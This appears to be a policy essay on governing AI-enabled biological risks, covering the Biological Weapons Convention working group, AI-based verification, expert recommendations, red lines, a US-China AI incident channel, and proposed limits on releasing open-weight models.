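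Nobody systematically checks whether countries comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. Parties make annual declarations about their civilian biological work, which other countries must take largely on trust. In a 2025 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Lucas Fluegel compares the treaty to a gentleman's agreement. Negotiators spent years on a verification system in the 1990s, but the United States refused to support it in 2001. A party that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

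In April 2026, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States of running more than 300 biological laboratories abroad in breach of the Convention and of using AI there to develop pathogens faster. He offered no documented evidence. The Convention has no routine inspections that could have disproved the claim, so it can keep damaging trust even if no one believes it.

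The Convention has had some success, however. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, points out that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators feared, and gives the Convention much of the credit. The Convention has made these weapons shameful, which discourages most governments but does little to stop an aggrieved individual with a laptop.

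### The working group's last week

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen it. The group's seven topics include verification, new science and technology, and help for countries that want to use biology peacefully. It was meant to finish in December 2025 but ended that month's session without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). Its last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, after two others that year, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*.

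By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report. That figure overstates the group's progress because it includes passages that delegates have accepted only in informal talks. On the first day of that session, some delegates rejected wording in the formal meeting that they had accepted informally. Every agreed passage remains provisional until the group adopts the whole report by consensus, so any one country can block it. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions.

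The unresolved parts of the draft cover the oldest disputes. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes how some states want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might contribute to a weapon. The draft would only set up another group to discuss verification, and delegates have argued over whether the group's results could be legally binding.

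The most relevant part for AI is a proposed science and technology mechanism. Experts acting in a personal capacity would advise the parties and report every year, and temporary working groups could study particular subjects, including AI. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, singled out AI in August when he mentioned reports of AI-designed viruses. The mechanism would give countries without an AI institute an assessment that did not come from the US government, the Chinese government or a company. But a leading developer may release several new models between annual reports, so the mechanism would be more useful for explaining what kinds of model need attention than for warning about a particular one.

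If the group succeeds in December, the Convention's review conference can act on its report in 2027. Meyer wants some decisions to take effect immediately at that conference, because any left for the following one would wait until 2032. If the group fails, the effort could end. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference that created the group, warned that the whole process "risks imploding". According to Guthrie, some delegates are already wondering whether to move the work to another forum. He thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, would be an obvious choice. It could support investigations of alleged attacks but would do little to prevent them.

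### An AI system to check compliance

President Trump proposed a different solution at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, saying his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, endorsed the idea, according to Responsible Statecraft. The United States and Russia rarely agree on this subject. Fluegel's commentary, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urges the Convention's parties to spend less time analysing the proposal's details and more time using the political opening.

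Trump gave almost no details of how AI would help with verification, and those details will eventually matter. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that AI could analyse the data needed for verification much faster than human analysts. A system might compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images, and flag a laboratory that seems too large for its stated purpose, after which people would decide whether to ask questions.

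This would speed up the analysis, but the Convention's weakness is that it gives nobody a right to the evidence. An AI system cannot check what a laboratory keeps in its freezers, and a government hiding a weapons programme will not declare it. Many anomalies would also be innocent, because vaccine plants and weapons plants can use much of the same equipment. If the system flagged hundreds of harmless laboratories for every illegal one, governments could use its output to support accusations like Medvedev's.

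Trust in the system would be another problem. Russia and the United States would each be unlikely to accept the findings of a model made by a company from the other country. An open-weight model would let every party inspect and rerun the analysis, but it would also let a violator test and revise its declarations until the model stopped flagging them. A useful first version could avoid these problems by working only on public information and helping human experts prepare questions. In August 2026 the American delegation was among those that questioned the words "legally binding" in the working group's text on verification, so the United States did not yet support compulsory checks, despite Trump's speech.

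### Recommendations from experts in rival countries

Experts in unofficial talks have agreed on more than their governments have. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) lists 20 proposals presented to the Convention's December 2025 meeting. INHR, a non-profit, runs a dialogue on military AI with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The dialogue formed a group on AI and biology in May 2024, with members from countries including China, India, Russia and the United States.

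The proposals cover both frontier models and specialised biology models, and concentrate on harms that could spread worldwide. Several deal directly with release:

- Governments should promote standards for testing before deployment, with thresholds based on what a model can do.
- Testers should examine combinations of models, robots and other tools, and not just one model at a time.
- Governments should consider when to limit access to the weights, code or training data of open models with dangerous abilities.
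- Where competition stops companies from adopting good practices voluntarily, governments should consider mandates and incentives.
- Each country should name one agency as its official technical contact on AI and biology, and governments should share information about threats.

INHR also warns testers not to make a biological design from an AI model in the laboratory if the result could be dangerous. They should use safe substitute experiments instead. Countries could easily agree on this rule, and it would reassure governments that a rival's testing was not weapons research.

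The endorsements come from Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, St Petersburg State University and the United Services Institution of India. None of these bodies can commit its government, and the members of the group took part as individuals. Both supporters and opponents of limits on open weights could sign the cautious wording, which is that governments should "consider" such limits and "under what circumstances" they might be appropriate. The endorsements show that specialists in rival countries recognise the same problems, but not that they would accept the same threshold.

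The most practical proposal is for each country to name a national contact. This would cost little, require no agreement on thresholds, and let officials in one country know whom to call in another.

### Red lines

A red line is a limit that no developer or government may cross, whatever the benefit. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, said after a meeting in Beijing that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures urged governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Dario Amodei has proposed an international ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

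Amodei's ban would be among the easiest red lines to agree on, because the Convention already forbids its parties from making these weapons by any method. An explicit ban could still go further by covering computer-based design work that stops short of making an agent, where the Convention is less clear. It could also require every government to make violations a crime, and give companies a reason to refuse a state customer.

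But a ban on use would not specify when a developer should hold a model back. A company could sign it in good faith and still publish weights that a terrorist later misused. The scientists' version from Beijing covers what a system can do, so it would apply directly to release decisions. It is also much harder to apply, because "substantially" has to be defined by a baseline, a type of user and a test, and without these every developer can claim that its model complies.

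A workable red line would be narrower. Governments could, for instance, agree to ban publishing the weights of any model that scores above a set level on a specified worst-case test until defenders have fixed certain weaknesses. This rule would attract less public support, but a tester could check whether a company had followed it.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes statements from both governments, which describe the arrangement in nearly the same words. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S.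 AI Dialogue". Neither of the quoted statements mentions biology.

The US and Chinese governments promised a further exchange in or by November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). That would be the most useful subject for reducing biological risks. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

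Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI, among other subjects. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders agreed to set up minimum guardrails, but the source is weak and the phrase is vague. The next day, Bessent gave the only concrete result, saying the presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither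 government has explained how it would monitor this.

The leaders talked about AI in November, which could generously be counted as the promised exchange. But neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of specialists, a swap of testing methods or a working channel for communicating about incidents.

### What a biological alert would need

The experts VOA interviewed for *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly discussed hacking. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for reporting incidents to each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm.

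For biological incidents, a trigger based on physical harm would come too late, because people would already be ill and health agencies would already be exchanging information. The trigger would be more useful when someone discovers that a model gives dangerous help, possibly months before anyone could use that help. The two governments would therefore need a biological trigger based on what a model can do, such as strong evidence that a widely available model has crossed an agreed threshold.

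Suppose American testers find that an open-weight model a Chinese company published yesterday could help make biological weapons. They could tell their Chinese counterparts the model's name and the general kind of danger, and ask them to have the official download page taken down. Meanwhile, both countries could warn their DNA suppliers. The testers would not need to share the questions they asked the model or its answers. Existing copies would remain, but fewer people would have one, and the suppliers could prepare. Chinese testers could do the same if they found the danger in an American model.

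The country giving the warning takes some risk, because any weapons specialists in the other country could learn from it which model to examine. The risk is small for a public model, which a state programme can test anyway, but greater for an unreleased one. In that case, the country may prefer to wait until its developer has fixed the fault before giving the warning.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the US and Chinese governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test calls would help. Every few months, officials could exchange a mock biological alert, check that someone competent answers and time how long the message takes to reach a developer.

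### What Chinese rules say about biology

Chinese officials and researchers already describe the danger in terms similar to those used in other countries. A national standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in 2024 and revised in 2025, lists the risk that AI could help people obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance and has no penalties of its own. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation that also endorsed INHR's list, published a framework for frontier developers that covers biological threats. It uses "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings.

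China also has powers that American officials lack. Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public must register them and pass a security assessment. These assessments have focused on forbidden content, but regulators could add a biological test to them. The larger gap is that rules for public services inside China don't necessarily apply to model weights that Chinese companies publish for use abroad.

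The two countries therefore don't have to begin by persuading each other that the risk exists. Specialists could use a first meeting to compare the Shanghai framework's yellow and red lines with OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds, and work out which models would cross each one.

### A proposal on open models

Goldsmith's brief for the Pacific Forum think tank, *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, starts from the premise that neither the United States nor China gains from letting dangerous open-weight models spread unchecked, because terrorists could use a model from either country against both.

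He recommends that the United States build a biological intelligence service that draws on government, industry, cyber specialists and open-source communities, and that watches public and dark-web forums for people collaborating on harmful models. The service would work mainly with allies but would not rule out exchanging intelligence with China. He also recommends that the United States work with its allies to develop standards for screening the private development of dangerous agents, with common risk criteria and reporting rules, and seek China's cooperation in good faith.

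Both measures would work mostly after a model's release. Watching forums may reveal that someone is adapting a model for harm, but the people involved often use false names, and by then the weights are public. Screening DNA orders makes the physical steps of building a weapon harder. Cooperation with China is especially valuable for this because it has so many DNA suppliers. Neither measure would settle which weights a developer should keep private.

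The United States and China could also agree on a rule for releasing open-weight models. Developers in both countries would run a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, and withhold the weights of any model that exceeded a fixed limit. Chinese officials may distrust such a rule, because openness has helped Chinese companies win users abroad, while several American rivals sell closed models. The rule would therefore have to bind American open-weight developers equally and apply only to dangerous biological abilities. The developer of a model that was too good at virology could still release it after bringing that ability below the limit, and models for programming or mathematics would be unaffected.

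### Distrust and export controls

The two governments are negotiating about safety while trying to hold back each other's technology. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Bessent said after the meeting that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

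These policies make each side suspicious of the other's safety proposals. Beijing may see a limit on open weights as another attempt to slow its companies, while Washington may see a Chinese request to examine testing methods as an attempt to learn how the best models work. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

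The pessimists have a strong case about ambitious agreements, but their case is weaker for small ones. Both governments made their promises on AI during the chip dispute, and warning the other side about a dangerous model does not require a concession on chips. The smaller arrangements would be more likely to last if the two sides kept them out of trade negotiations, so that a new tariff did not lead either side to stop using the incident channel.

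### Secret tests and software nobody can inspect

Governments have the same reasons to hide their biological test questions from a rival as to classify them at home. A detailed list of a model's correct answers would be even more sensitive, because it would point a weapons programme to the most useful answers.

American and Chinese testers could keep their questions secret from each other by testing in parallel. Each side would test the same open-weight model with its own questions and share only a verdict, such as below, near or above an agreed threshold. Both would also run a shared set of harmless questions. If their scores on that set differed greatly, they would know that their test conditions differed and could resolve this before debating the verdict. If only the verdicts differed, a third country's institute could also test the model.

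Checking what a developer does with its software is harder. Inspectors can record a model's fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file of weights. The code changes if anyone alters the file, so inspectors can use it later to confirm that another file is the same model. But they learn nothing from it about a second model that the developer never showed them. Someone who receives answers over the internet also cannot calculate the fingerprint of the model that produced them.

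Public releases are much easier to monitor than secret development. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so a breach of an agreement not to publish would usually be discovered within days. American hosted models are harder for China to check because Anthropic, for example, does not serve users there. A neutral institute with access to both countries' hosted models could do this checking. An agreement on what companies release could therefore work with little inspection, unlike one on what governments may train in secret.

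### Weapons programmes and poorer countries

No release agreement would stop a state weapons programme. A government can train its own model, remove the safeguards from an open one or order a domestic company to help. It could also claim that its work is defensive, since the Convention allows defensive work. The agreement would still protect people from individuals and small groups, and a government with a secret programme may want that protection as much as any other. Such a government could sign, encourage others to limit what their scientists can use and exempt itself. Exemptions for defensive research should therefore be narrow, and the other parties should be able to question them.

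For decades, some poorer countries that import biological equipment and materials have wanted the right to challenge refusals to sell to them. If they see limits on AI models as another export control, they can block progress in any forum that works by consensus. Poorer countries also find it harder to take part in negotiations. Some delegations in Geneva have only one person available most of the time, so they cannot follow several negotiations at once. Thirty-three experts from developing countries attended the working group's August session with sponsorship from donors.

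Countries that would lose access to the best models object to restrictions on grounds of both fairness and safety. A health ministry without these models will detect an outbreak later, and the disease may then reach the countries that imposed the limits. Governments that want support for restrictions could offer something in return, such as vetted access for public-health laboratories, money for testing staff and a share of the computing power they need. The working group's proposed mechanism for international cooperation could handle requests for this help if the parties adopt it.

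### Which steps need trust

The possible steps differ in what a government has to reveal and in what it has to believe about a rival.

| Step | What a government reveals | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | The wording it would accept | Almost nothing |
| Incident calls | That a particular model is dangerous | That the other side will answer and pass the warning on |
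| Parallel tests of public models | A verdict and the test conditions | That the other side reports its verdict honestly, which a third country can check |
| Joint tests of unreleased models | What its companies' best models can do | That the testers will not copy or leak what they learn |
| An agreed delay | Roughly how close its developers are to a dangerous ability | That no rival is preparing a release in secret |
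| Inspection of laboratories and computing centres | Sensitive sites and equipment | That the inspectors are not spies |

Governments could start with common definitions because they can work on these in public. The definitions would need to specify the kind of user, the tools used for comparison and whether the danger includes spreading an agent as well as making it. They should also cover more than human disease. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, a commentary for the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) argues that measures under the Convention must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel. A threshold that mentions only human infection would miss a model that could help someone cause a famine by destroying a staple crop.

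Countries could start incident calls and parallel tests within months, since neither requires a treaty or access to a rival's secrets. Close allies could realistically test unreleased models together, as the American and British institutes already have. The United States and China would need much better relations than they had in November 2026 to do the same.

Two governments could only partly verify an agreed delay. They could not confirm that no company was secretly preparing a launch, but they would soon see the launch itself and could then free their own developers from the promise. This makes a short delay safer to accept than a long one. For example, they could agree to withhold the weights of models with a specified ability for 60 days while DNA suppliers install an update, and renew the promise only if both had kept it.
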